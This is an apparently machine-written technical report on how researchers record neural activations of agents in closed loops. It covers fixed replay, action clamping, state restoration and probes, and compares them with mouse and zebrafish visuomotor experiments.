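# Action-clamped and state-restored recording designs for agents in closed loops

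## Agents in closed loops and how their activations are recorded

Action-clamped and state-restored recordings are experiments on the internal activity of artificial agents. In an action-clamped recording, a researcher chooses which actions the agent carries out and records its neural network while the agent observes the results. In a state-restored recording, the researcher returns the agent's surroundings, its memory or both to a saved point before recording. These methods are needed because an agent's actions partly determine what it perceives next, so a researcher who only watches has little control over the network's inputs.

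An agent is a system that acts on an environment, such as a simulated maze, a video game, or a computer with files and a web browser. At each time step, the agent receives an observation from the environment and picks an action, and then the environment changes. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action or into probabilities over actions. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more of a numerical reward.

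Most interesting environments are partially observable, meaning that the observation leaves out something that matters. Walls block the view, sensors are noisy, or the important event happened a while ago. An agent there needs its history to act well, including its past actions as well as its observations, as *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021) points out. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so practical agents carry a summary instead.

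### The loop in four equations

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write the whole exchange as four functions:

$$\text{World state:}\quad w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega)$$
$$\text{Observation:}\quad o_t = O(w_t, \omega)$$
$$\text{Memory state:}\quad m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega)$$
$$\text{Action:}\quad a_t = A(m_t, \omega)$$

Here $w_t$ is the world state at step $t$, meaning everything in the environment that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can see it. The observation $o_t$ is the part that reaches the agent. The memory state $m_t$ is everything the agent carries from one step to the next, and $a_t$ is the action. In order from the top line down, the previous action moves the world to a new state, the new state produces an observation, the observation updates the memory, and the memory produces an action.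 That action enters the first line at step $t+1$, which closes the loop.

The remaining symbol, $\omega$, is the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its seemingly random draws. It determines where objects start, how an opponent moves, and which action the agent samples when its policy allows several. Déletang and colleagues start from a probabilistic version and then move all the randomness into $\omega$, which makes the four functions deterministic. A live website has no such seed, but where there is one, the same seed and starting states give the same run every time. If a researcher then changes one term, any later difference must come from that change.

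Many real agents have one more input, which the third equation lacks:

$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, \omega)$$

The extra term is the previous-action input, an optional channel that gives the agent the last executed action. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) tabulates 18 earlier implementations of agents with recurrent memory (POMDP is short for partially observable Markov decision process, the formal name for the setting above). Fourteen of them feed actions back to the agent, and the other four supply only observations. Language-model agents usually have the channel because the text they wrote at the last step stays in the text they process at the next one. The channel carries the agent's own last choice while it acts freely, but if a researcher forces a different action, the channel carries that action instead.

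### Where the memory sits

A plain feedforward network has no memory, so its output depends only on its current input. The usual remedy is frame stacking, which gives the network its last few observations together. The stack is then the memory state, and observations that drop out of it are lost.

A recurrent network instead carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, and mixes each new observation into it. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used a hidden state of 512 numbers for agents that forage in a large simulated arena. The two common designs are the GRU and the LSTM. An LSTM carries a second list, so a complete copy of its memory must include both.

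Transformers, the architecture behind language models, work from a context, which is the sequence of tokens processed so far. A token is a piece of a word or, in a game-playing agent, an encoded observation or action. To avoid reprocessing the whole sequence at every step, implementations store two vectors, a key and a value, for every past token at every layer, and reuse them when processing later tokens. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), this key-value cache reduces the work per step from growing with the square of the sequence length to growing in proportion to it.

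The cache fits the equations above. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats it as the memory state and writes the update in the same form as $M$, with the old cache and the incoming token as inputs and the new cache as output. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) adds that this is exact because later tokens never alter what the model computed for earlier ones. The context and the cache are therefore two forms of the same memory, one raw and one processed, and anyone with the weights and the full context can rebuild the cache. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) call such models recurrent networks with a hidden state of unlimited size. A transformer keeps every token until the context window fills up, whereas a conventional recurrent network has to compress its past into a fixed space.

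A network can have the full past available and still use it poorly. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained networks to track the hidden state of small machines, such as a counter that flips between even and odd, with the right answers supplied during training. A GRU was perfect on sequences four times longer than those it had trained on. A network limited to a window of recent steps fell to chance on the longer sequences. A plain transformer also fell to chance on the even-or-odd task (0.54 accuracy), although it had access to the full context.

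### Activations, encodings and probes

Activations are the numbers that a network's units output while processing an input. Some, such as a recurrent hidden state, also serve as memory. Most exist for only one step and are lost unless saved.

Activations are easy to save in software. *Recording activations*, a documentation page for the reinforcement-learning library nnx-ppo, shows a typical result: one array per layer, indexed by time step, parallel copy of the environment, and unit. A separate flag marks the steps after an episode has ended so that the analyst can discard them. The recorder doesn't change any layer's output, so recording doesn't affect what the network computes.

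Activations are of little use without a record of the observation, action and world state at every step. The world state should include the parts the agent could not see, because those are often what the researcher wants to look for. Simmons-Edler and colleagues logged network states, actions and environment variables at each time step, but could not log the exact position of every tree, rock and lake, which limited what they could learn about how their agents use landmarks. In the notation above, row $t$ must pair the activations with the observation that had just arrived and the action that had not yet taken effect. An offset of one row can turn a test for the agent's next action into a test for its previous one.

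An encoding is information about some variable that a researcher can read from the activations. The standard tool for finding one is a probe, a simple model trained to predict the variable. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes as

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h + b_{\text{probe}})$$

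where $h$ is the vector of activations, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $g$ turns scores into a prediction, and training sets $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$. Raw accuracy flatters a probe when one answer is much more common than the others. Allchin therefore reports recovery, $(\text{acc} - \text{maj})/(1 - \text{maj})$, where acc is the probe's accuracy on fresh data and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer. With two equally common answers, 90% accuracy is a recovery of 0.8. Allchin also keeps all the steps of an episode on the same side of the split between training and test data, since neighbouring steps look so alike that a mixed split would partly test the probe on what it had already seen.

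A high score means that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can use, but a low score could mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Neither score shows that the agent uses the information. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which probes a language-model agent just before it acts, therefore makes only predictive claims, not causal ones.

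### A corridor with a cue

The running example is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the foot of a corridor, where a cue shows which way to turn at the far end. The observations can be as simple as those in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which are three numbers. The first two give the cue and the third gives the position along the corridor. At step 1 the agent receives (1, 0, 0) for "left" or (0, 1, 0) for "right", and from step 2 onwards the first two numbers are zero. The agent reaches the junction at step 21, after 20 moves forward. To turn correctly, it has to remember one bit, left or right, for 20 steps.

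Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, built the same kind of maze to test only memory. A perfect agent earns a return of 1.0, while the best possible agent without memory has to guess at the junction and averages 0.5. Their LSTM agents began to fail when they had to remember the cue over 250 steps, and their transformer agents managed 1,500. Twenty steps is easy by comparison, so if a trained agent turns correctly every time and a probe still finds no cue halfway along, the recording or the probe is more likely to be at fault than the agent's memory. The memory may also hold more than the task requires. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), agents that learned such corridors by imitating an expert carried between 1.0 and 1.5 bits for a one-bit cue.

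If an agent walks straight ahead, its observation at step 10 is (0, 0, 0.45) whichever cue it saw. Any difference in its activations between left-cue and right-cue runs must therefore have come through memory. The corridor is so narrow that the researcher gets this control without any extra work.

### Why free runs are hard to compare

Suppose the corridor is widened so that the agent can walk along either wall and see which is nearer. In a free-running recording, the agent chooses and executes its own actions. If it drifts to the left wall after a left cue and to the right wall after a right cue, the observation at step 10 reveals the cue, and a probe could score 100% even if the agent has no memory (Déletang and colleagues trained a memoryless agent that solved a maze in this way). A probe might score 80% on a second agent that keeps to the middle, from memory alone. Comparing the scores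 would then wrongly suggest that the first agent remembers better.

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a goal in a maze with a shortcut that was sometimes open and otherwise closed by a pink wall. Over training, the activations on the way to the shortcut grew more distinct from those on the way to the long route. A well-trained agent takes the shortcut almost whenever it is open, so it sees the wall mainly on its long-route runs, while a beginner takes the long route whether or not the shortcut is open. Some of the growing difference could therefore come from seeing the wall rather than from learning to encode a plan. When Liu and Borisyuk made every agent follow the same recorded actions, the distinction still grew with training, but the differences between agents trained with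 the shortcut open at different frequencies shrank or disappeared.

Allchin measured a similar effect. An agent that steers a hidden counter spends more time in some of the counter's states than in others, and this uneven sampling can inflate a probe's score. On a counter with five states, recovery was 0.48 on the agent's own runs and 0.26 when the same frozen network processed random play. But for most of the 153 hidden machines, switching to random play did not change whether the probe recovered the state. The probe still failed on 102 of the 106 machines where it had failed on the agent's own runs, and it also failed on ten others.

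For language-model agents, the task itself can be a confounder. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines monitors that try to predict whether a run will fail. It measures them by the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance level. A predictor that used only how often the agent fails each task scored 0.945 when all tasks were pooled. It scored 0.5 between runs of the same task, because it gives them all the same risk score. Probes on hidden states from early in a run also did poorly when tested within a single task. A probe with a high pooled score may therefore be detecting only which task the agent was given.

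### Designs that take control of the loop

In each remedy, the researcher takes control of some part of the four equations. The remedies' names vary between papers, and the names used here describe what the researcher does.

Fixed replay feeds the agent a stored sequence of observations that its actions cannot change, while its memory continues to update. Two agents can therefore receive identical inputs, but Liu and Borisyuk warn that controlled stimuli can weaken an encoding or hide it entirely.

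In action clamping, the researcher runs the environment live but substitutes prescribed actions for the agent's choices, and the agent observes the results. Liu and Borisyuk's "prescribed trajectories" are an example. In the wide corridor, a researcher could move both agents down the middle and probe them at step 10.

In state restoration, the researcher saves a snapshot of the world state, the agent's memory state, or both, and returns the system to that snapshot before recording. The choice of which state to restore matters. If the researcher restores only the world from step 10 and gives the agent a blank memory, the agent is halfway down a corridor with no cue in memory.

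Branching means starting several continuations from one snapshot and varying a chosen factor between them. For example, two branches from step 10 might have the same cue in memory and the same seed, but the agent is sent forward in one and held still for a step in the other.

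## What fixed replay preserves and what it loses

The usual objection to fixed replay is that it breaks the loop between action and perception. But "keeping the loop intact" runs together three properties, and a recording can have some of them without the others:

1. The observations follow from the executed actions. If the agent steps left, it next sees the view from one step further left.
2. The executed actions are the agent's own choices.
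3. The memory state is one that the agent would have at that point if it had got there by itself.

Suppose a trained agent walks freely to step 10 of the corridor with the cue, and a researcher then forces it one step back. Its view changes to match and its memory still holds the cue, but it did not choose the step. If the researcher instead starts the agent at step 10 with a blank memory, it chooses its own actions and sees their results, but its memory does not hold the cue.

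| Design | Do observations follow from executed actions? | Are the actions the agent's own? | Does the memory fit that point in the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-running recording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed replay | No, the agent's outputs change nothing | No output takes effect; the logged actions are its own only if the log is | Yes for its own complete log from the right starting memory, otherwise not guaranteed |
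| Action clamping | Yes | Only where the prescribed action happens to match its choice | Depends on whether it would have produced that history |
| State restoration | Yes, once the run resumes | Yes, once the run resumes | Yes if the researcher restores the matching memory too, no if it starts blank |
| Branching | Yes | Yes in a placebo branch, which repeats the original action; no at a step with a forced alternative | Yes at the branching point if the snapshot includes memory; later it reflects the branch |

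In fixed replay, actions never affect observations. This matters less than it seems to for a network that has stopped learning.

### Replaying a complete log to a frozen network

A frozen network is one whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $h_t$ for the activations at step $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ for any random draws inside the network itself. Then

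$$h_t = H_\theta(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, \varepsilon_t)$$
$$m_t = M_\theta(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, \varepsilon_t)$$

The other symbols keep their earlier meanings, and the $a_{t-1}$ term applies only to agents with a previous-action input. The argument needs four premises:

1. The weights $\theta$ are the same in the replay as in the original run.
2. The world affects the network only through $o_t$ and, where the channel exists, $a_{t-1}$.
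3. The log holds all of these inputs in order, and the replay starts from the original memory $m_0$.
4. The internal draws $\varepsilon_t$ are the same, either because the researcher reuses the seed or because the network makes no random draws.

At step 1, every term on the right matches the original run, so $h_1$ and $m_1$ match as well. Every term then matches at step 2, and so on to the end of the log, so the replay reproduces all the activations. The world state does not appear on the right-hand side, so the activations don't depend on whether the observations came from a running simulator or a file.

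Replay matches the original run only up to numerical error. Computers round their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware or the number of runs processed together. These errors can grow over a long run, but under replay they don't affect what the agent observes. If rounding changes a nearly tied choice from "left" to "right", a live rerun takes the agent somewhere else, while a replay still supplies the next observation from the log.

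The third premise is the easiest to violate by accident. Some networks also receive the last reward or an episode-start flag, and these count as inputs. A language-model agent's transcript might omit the hidden instructions at the top of its context or contain a shortened tool result. Either one makes the log incomplete, even though it looks fine to a reader.

For an animal, acting in a live world may well be different from watching a recording. In a frozen network, any such difference can affect the activations only through the terms on the right-hand side of the equations, so anyone who claims a difference has to show which of those terms carries it.

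A perfect replay of an agent's own log reproduces everything in the free run, including confounds such as a drift towards the wall on the cued side. It lets researchers record layers that nobody saved the first time, but it gives them no new control over the stimuli. To get that control, they have to change the log or feed it to a different agent, and then the replay is no longer guaranteed to match the free run.

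### Where a loss can come from

Suppose a probe finds an encoding in free runs but not in replays. "The loop was open" does not explain the loss, because one of the premises must have failed somewhere specific:

- The stimuli may be ones that the agent's policy would not produce. This happens when the log comes from another agent or from a script. The activations are still the network's true response to those inputs, but training may never have exposed it to anything like them. Liu and Borisyuk's warning that controlled stimuli can weaken an encoding fits this case.
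- The memory may have started blank, or in a state from some other run.
- The previous-action input may be missing or wrong. A replay script might fill the channel with zeros, or with the action that the agent has just chosen instead of the one in the log.
- The weights may come from a different checkpoint, which is a copy saved at another stage of training. Researchers often do this on purpose to see how an encoding develops, but a later checkpoint would also have chosen different actions and so seen different things.
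- The internal noise may differ. Some networks switch off random units or add random numbers to their activations, and a new seed then gives new activations for the same inputs.

Several of these can occur together. For example, replaying a log from an early checkpoint to a later checkpoint that starts with a blank memory combines three of them.

### A replay that starts after the cue

Suppose a researcher wants only the walk down the corridor and cuts the log to steps 2 to 20. The cut removes the only row that shows the cue, and the remaining rows are the same for left-cue and right-cue runs. If the replay starts from a reset memory, the agent's memory will hold no information about which cue appeared in the original run.

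If the replay starts from a blank memory, the network starts in the same state and receives the same inputs in both kinds of run, so its activations are the same apart from internal noise, which carries no information about the cue. If the cues are equally common, no probe can identify the cue with more than 50% accuracy, however good the agent's memory is.

A researcher who compared this result with the perfect score in the live run might conclude that the agent has to act to keep the cue in mind. To test that, the researcher can put the missing row back at the start of the replay or load the memory saved after step 1. Either change restores the live activations, even though the agent still has no control over what it sees.

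The opposite mistake is possible in the widened corridor. If the agent drifted during the live run, a replay cut in the same way still contains information about the cue, so a probe could find the cue even though the network started blank.

How much of the log a replay needs depends on the agent's kind of memory. For an agent with a stack of four observations, the last four are enough. Such an agent would also lose the cue at step 5 of the live run, so replay would not be the cause of the loss.

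### Why the argument does not carry over to animals

Neuroscientists face the same choice between free behaviour and controlled stimuli, and several of their experiments found large differences between the two. But none of the four premises holds for an animal. Its brain keeps learning during the session, experimenters can't reset its memory or repeat its internal noise, and the log is incomplete. They can play back what a mouse saw while it ran, but not the commands its brain sent to its legs or the feeling of running.

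The signals missing from replay reach the neurons that these experiments record. *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) reviews evidence that running drives activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) even without a visual stimulus. The thesis also reports that a secondary motor area sends V1 predictions of visual flow, the movement of the scene past a moving animal. V1 therefore has something like a previous-action input. When a mouse stands still during a playback of its own run, that input doesn't match the visual flow it sees. An agent's activations would probably also change if its previous-action input didn't match the replayed observations.

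The playback may also alter the brain's general state. According to *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex*, the activity of nerve fibres that release serotonin depends on the recent history of coupling between movement and vision, which includes any long playback session.

### Halting the scene in front of a running mouse

Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener introduced the best-known version of the experiment in 2012, and the review *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* describes its design. In the closed-loop condition, which this report calls a free-running recording, a mouse runs on a ball and its running moves it along a virtual tunnel on a screen. In the open-loop condition, which is fixed replay, the mouse sees the visual flow from an earlier trial whatever it does.

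When the experimenters froze the closed-loop scene for one second, some neurons became much more active. Their activity rose with the difference between the visual flow the mouse's running should have produced and the slower flow on the screen. Neuroscientists call this a mismatch response, and many interpret it as a prediction error, in which the brain expected the scene to keep moving but it stopped.

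If that reading is right, the response should depend on having learned how running moves the scene. Attinger and colleagues tested this by raising mice in the dark from birth, except for six two-hour sessions in virtual reality. They trained the mice in pairs. One mouse's running moved the scene, and the other mouse, which neuroscientists call "yoked", saw the same scene but couldn't control it. This is fixed replay, except that the input comes live from another mouse instead of from a stored log.

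The experimenters then recorded all the mice in closed loop, halting the visual flow for one second at random times, and afterwards played each mouse its own visual flow, halts included. Attinger reports that 865 of 2,259 excitatory neurons (38%) responded to the closed-loop halts in nine mice with coupled experience, compared with 425 of 2,104 (20%) in nine yoked mice. The coupled mice showed no overall response to the same halts during playback, while the yoked mice responded about equally in both conditions. Responses to the start of running and to the start of visual flow were similar in the two groups, so generally weaker visual or movement signals in the yoked mice are unlikely to explain the difference.

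*NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* describes mismatch responses in mice raised without coupling as "absent". That is too strong, since a fifth of the neurons responded. The yoked mice did not, however, respond more strongly to the closed-loop halts than to the replayed ones. The paper also describes older experiments in which kittens wore a collar that hid the independent movements of their paws. These kittens later failed at visually guided reaching, although they still extended their paws normally when they approached a surface.

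Both rearing experiments concern what the brain learned, which corresponds to training in an artificial agent. Yoking a mouse for six sessions is more like training a different checkpoint than recording an existing one differently. Only the later comparison between live and replayed halts is relevant to recording design.

Attinger proposes that these neurons subtract visual flow from running. Running excites them, visual flow inhibits them, and the two balance while the scene moves as it should. When the scene halts, the inhibition stops but the excitation remains. Consistent with this, strongly responding neurons tended to be more active when the mouse ran and less active when the scene moved. However, a simple model with both inputs explained only 6% of the variance, compared with 2% for flow alone and 3% for running alone.

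### The objection from visual tuning

Attinger analysed only the playback halts that occurred while the mouse was not running, so the two conditions differed both in whether the mouse controlled the scene and in whether it was running. This weakens the experiment because running is known to amplify visual responses in V1.

In *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, Muzzu and Saleem (2021) argued that these signals could arise without any prediction. Many V1 neurons prefer still or slow patterns, so they should become more active when a pattern stops, especially if the mouse is running. Muzzu and Saleem showed mice drifting stripes whose motion never depended on running, and stopped the stripes for one second in a random quarter of trials. Of 1,019 recorded units (signals attributed to single neurons), 615 responded reliably to the stops, 345 of them by firing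 more. The responses were larger during running.

Several details favour the simpler explanation. A mouse running forward should expect flow from front to back, but the stops produced similar responses for all eight directions of motion. Neurons that fired more at a stop mostly responded best to still patterns when tested separately. Mice that had seen the moving stripes on 8 to 13 earlier days had about the same share of responding neurons as mice that had never seen them (58% against 60%). Although the mice had never controlled the stripes, 13% of the units met the earlier criterion for a mismatch neuron, a response at least twice as strong during running.

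The study did not include a closed-loop condition, however. It could show that visual tuning and running produce something that looks like a mismatch response, but not that they produce all of it. In Muzzu and Saleem (2023), in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, the same researchers accept this and separate the two effects. Let $C_{\text{run}}$ be the response to a closed-loop halt while running, $P_{\text{run}}$ the response to a playback halt while running, and $P_{\text{still}}$ the response to a playback halt while standing. The earlier comparison is then a sum:

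$$C_{\text{run}} - P_{\text{still}} = (C_{\text{run}} - P_{\text{run}}) + (P_{\text{run}} - P_{\text{still}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of control over the scene, and the second is the effect of running on the response to the same picture. The first bracket doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of control, because a mouse that runs during playback already sees flow that doesn't match its speed before any halt.

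Keller's group replied with the missing comparison, using recordings from two earlier studies. In mice raised with coupled experience, the response to closed-loop halts exceeded the response to playback halts during running. Muzzu and Saleem call this a convincing demonstration at the level of the whole population. In mice raised without coupling, the two running conditions gave comparable responses, yet closed-loop halts still gave more than playback halts seen while standing. The older comparison would have found a mismatch effect there by mistake. (Attinger's original analysis had found those last two responses to be about equal.)

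So both sides were partly right, at least for mice raised in the dark with a few hours of virtual reality. Muzzu and Saleem pointed out that nobody had yet made the comparison in normally raised mice or used it to classify individual neurons. Earlier studies had counted about 10% of active neurons as mismatch neurons, and the stricter test would probably lower that figure.

A large community experiment may fill the gap. Each of its sessions includes an open-loop replay of a closed-loop block as a control, according to the Allen Institute's *predictive processing ophys*. The institute's *Meeting Notes* (2026) record that production of the final data had started by February 2026.

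### Newer experiments from 2026

Vasilevskaya and Keller (2026), in *A functional influence based circuit motif*, kept the screen grey and used light to activate neurons in layer 5, a deep layer of V1, tying the strength of the light to the mouse's running speed. When they cut the light for one second as the mouse ran, neurons in the upper layers responded strongly. They then replayed the same light pattern, including the cuts, and found that the loss of stimulation alone could not explain the response. Neurons that responded strongly to the cuts also tended to respond strongly when a moving scene halted.

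A preference for still stripes cannot produce this result directly, because there were no stripes. The effect of running is harder to exclude. The methods section gives a minimum running speed of 2.7 cm/s for the closed-loop cuts but none for the replayed ones. In the same paper, activating layer 5 inhibited some upper-layer neurons more strongly during running, so release from that inhibition might be larger in a running mouse even without a learned prediction. One reviewer asked whether the response depends on how long the artificial coupling has been in place. The answer would help show whether the mice had learned the coupling.

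In another test relevant to visual tuning, they reversed the coupling so that running forward made the scene move forward, and then halted the scene. These halts tended to activate different neurons from halts under normal coupling, although the mouse was running and the stripes stood still in both cases. A neuron that simply prefers still stripes should respond to both kinds of halt, but one that is also sensitive to the direction of the preceding motion might respond to only one.

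*Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller, 2026) reports a similar difference in people. Participants wearing a headset walked around a virtual corridor while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Every 10 to 15 seconds the scene froze for half a second, which produced a strong response over the visual cortex that peaked after 180 milliseconds. The response was much smaller when participants watched a playback of their own walk. The difference remained in a separate group who watched a playback of someone else's walk before walking themselves, so it was not caused by participants getting used to the halts.

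The participants sat during playback, so movement again differed between conditions. Solyga and colleagues partly address this. After each halt the scene jumped to the participant's current position, and this jump produced similar responses in both conditions. If walking amplified all visual responses, the response to the jump should also have been larger when participants walked. But walking could amplify some visual responses more than others, so a comparison with people who walk during playback would be more decisive. It might also be unpleasant, as about 23% of participants already felt strong nausea while sitting.

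### Feedback and noise in larval zebrafish

Buckley and Toyoizumi (2018), in *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity*, looked at fluctuations in activity instead of responses to a halt. They re-analysed recordings from drug-paralysed larval zebrafish. A computer turned swimming commands recorded from the fish's motor neurons into movement of a striped pattern, so the fish could "swim" without moving. When the fish controlled the pattern, synchronous fluctuations across the brain became smaller. The reduction was larger in neurons that contributed more to linking vision with swimming. Since the fish never moved, sensations from a moving body cannot explain the difference.

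Their theory treats the brain's overall activity $B$ as a quantity that decays over a time $\tau$, receives outside input $I$ and internal noise $\xi$ of variance $\sigma^2$, and affects itself through the world with strength $w$:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -\frac{B}{\tau} + wB + I(t) + \xi(t)$$

With the loop open, $w$ is zero, the variance of $B$ is $\sigma^2\tau/2$, and a steady input changes $B$ by $\tau$ times the input's size. Closing the loop divides both the variance and this change by $1 - w\tau$. In the paper's example, $\tau = 1.05$ and $w = -0.5$, so the divisor is about 1.5 and both fall by about a third. The feedback is negative, so the world's response counteracts any change in activity.

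Feedback through the world is probably not the only cause of such calming. In rodents, moving the whiskers calms cortical activity even after surgeons cut the nerve that carries sensation from the whiskers. Buckley and Toyoizumi found that the calming began later when the nerve was cut, which suggests that sensory feedback normally contributes.

In the equation, playing back the recorded feedback $wB(t)$ from a closed-loop run as a fixed input reproduces the original $B(t)$ if the starting value, outside input and noise are the same. This agrees with the argument about complete logs, although opening the loop changes the activity when the noise is new. The recorded feedback then no longer opposes the current fluctuations, so over repeated playbacks $B$ varies around its average with the full open-loop variance, $\sigma^2\tau/2$.

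The same thing can happen in a frozen agent with internal noise, or in one whose activations a researcher alters during a replay. If a disturbance made the agent veer left in the wide corridor during a live run, it would see the wall approach and could steer away. In a replay, the stored view stays in the middle of the corridor, so the agent never receives the observation that would prompt a correction.

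## Forcing logged actions while the agent sees the consequences

Action clamping would not give that agent its correction either, because its choices still have no effect. But its observations now come from a live environment that responds to the actions the researcher executes, so if the researcher moves a wall or sends the agent the other way, the agent sees the result.

### The procedure

The researcher needs a list of actions, $a^*_1, a^*_2, \dots$, from a log or a script. Before the run, the researcher puts the world and the agent's memory into their starting states and gives the previous-action input its usual start-of-episode value. Each step then goes as follows:

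1. Run the network's forward pass on the observation $o_t$, the memory $m_{t-1}$ and, if the channel exists, the last executed action $a^*_{t-1}$. This gives the activations $h_t$, the new memory $m_t$ and a probability for each available action.
2. Save the activations, the probabilities and the agent's preferred action $\hat a_t$, along with the observation and the world state.
3. Execute $a^*_t$ in the environment instead of $\hat a_t$.
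4. Pass $a^*_t$ to the previous-action input for the next step.
5. Read $o_{t+1}$ from the live environment and return to step 1.

The world and the memory then follow

$$w_{t+1} = W(w_t, a^*_t, \omega), \qquad m_{t+1} = M(m_t, o_{t+1}, a^*_t, \omega)$$

and $\hat a_t$ appears in neither equation. It is still worth saving. If a researcher forces a right turn at the end of the T-maze after a left cue, a preferred action of "left" shows that the agent still had the cue and was about to use it.

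If the agent and the environment draw from the same random number generator, and the clamped run skips the draw that would have picked the agent's action, every later draw shifts by one place. An opponent may then move differently, which the researcher did not intend. Giving the agent and the environment separate generators is safer, as is sampling the agent's action anyway and discarding it.

### Feeding back the wrong action

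The easiest mistake to make is in step 4. The code may automatically store the agent's own choice, instead of the logged action, as the next previous-action input. The network then receives the result of one action labelled as the result of another.

*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) includes a test environment, Ring World, that shows the damage. Ring World has ten positions in a circle, and the agent moves one place clockwise or anticlockwise at each step. It observes a single bit, which is on at only one position, so between visits to that position it can only know where it is by keeping count of its moves. Suppose the agent chooses to go clockwise and the researcher moves it anticlockwise. If the network receives "clockwise" as its previous action, its count is two places out after one step,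 and nothing corrects it until the bit next comes on. A probe for position would then fail, and the researcher might conclude that forced movement stops the agent from tracking its position, when the actual cause is that the script gave the network the wrong action.

The error can also corrupt what an agent infers about its surroundings. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) trains agents in a small world with two hidden versions, and gives one of its recurrent agents the previous action as input so that the network can match each action with its result. If that input is wrong, a normal result could count as evidence for the wrong version.

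For a language-model agent, step 4 means writing the logged command into the context as if the model had produced it. If the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the researcher must also decide whether to keep that text. If it is kept, the agent argues for opening one file and then opens another. Deleting it makes the history cleaner, but the agent then acts without the reasoning it would normally have written.

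### How the action enters the network

A wrong or unexpected action does different things in different networks. Schlegel and colleagues compare several ways of building the previous-action input. Let $x_t$ be the observation $o_t$ and the old memory $m_{t-1}$ joined into one list. A simple recurrent network with no action input computes

$$m_t = \tanh(W^x x_t + b)$$

where $W^x$ and $b$ are learned weights. The additive version adds a term for the last action, which it encodes as a list of zeros with a single one:

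$$m_t = \tanh(W^x x_t + W^a a_{t-1} + b)$$

The multiplicative version instead has a separate weight matrix for each action and uses the one that matches the last action:

$$m_t = \tanh(W_{a_{t-1}} x_t)$$

The effect of the mistake in step 4 depends on how the network receives the action. With no action input, the mistake has no effect, because a forced action can reach the network only through the observation. In the additive network, it shifts the sum inside the tanh by $W^a(a^*_{t-1} - \hat a_{t-1})$, regardless of what the agent has seen or remembers. In the multiplicative network, the change is $(W_{a^*_{t-1}} - W_{\hat a_{t-1}})x_t$. The network has applied the wrong matrix to its memory, so the size of the error depends on what is in that memory.

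Multiplication requires more weights. With 15 memory units in Ring World, the multiplicative network would need 510 weights, compared with 285 for the additive one. For a network the size of those that play Atari games, Schlegel and colleagues put the figures at 38 million and 2 million. They also tried a "factored" version, which approximates the multiplicative network with fewer weights, and a "deep additive" version, which passes the action through a separate small network before adding it.

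All the networks had about the same number of weights to keep the comparison fair, so the multiplicative ones had fewer memory units. In Ring World, the simple multiplicative network had 12 and the simple additive one had 15. The agents moved at random and learned to predict when the bit would come on. Over 50 runs of 300,000 steps, the multiplicative networks made the smallest errors, followed by the factored networks and then the additive ones. The simple multiplicative network learned the task even when training traced each error back through only six steps, fewer than it takes to go round the ring.

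The results in mazes depended on whether the agent's actions affected what it had to remember. In an ordinary T-maze like the one in this report, all the networks did about equally well, and a GRU with no action input had the best median score and the smallest spread. The cue means the same thing however the agent moves, so knowing the last action helps little. Schlegel and colleagues then made a version in which the agent must turn before moving in a new direction, and what it sees depends on which way it faces. Networks with no action input failed to learn this maze, and so did the additive and deep additive ones within 300,000 steps. The multiplicative networks did best.

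The researchers collected 1,000 steps of memory states from trained Ring World agents and plotted them in two dimensions. In the multiplicative network, the states grouped mainly by position. In the additive network, they also separated strongly by the last action, even after 500,000 training steps. These plots come from a few hand-picked runs, so they are suggestive at most. If the pattern is general, a clamped run and a free run could differ in an additive network simply because the last actions differed. A researcher can check for this by comparing only steps that share the same last action.

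Schlegel and colleagues also forced actions, in a small experiment they call preliminary. They took multiplicative agents that had already learned the turning maze, started them facing down the corridor, and forced two steps forward before giving them control. The forced steps carry the agent past the start, so it has to remember to go back and look at the cue, or find it some other way. Some agents trained on this start for 60,000 steps, while others worked up to it through a hand-designed series of easier forced starts. Schlegel and colleagues take the results as a sign that a graded series can make an agent's behaviour depend on events further in its past, without longer training sequences. But the experiment used clamping to teach agents that kept learning throughout, so it doesn't show how a frozen network's activations respond to a forced move.

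### When a live world is worth the trouble

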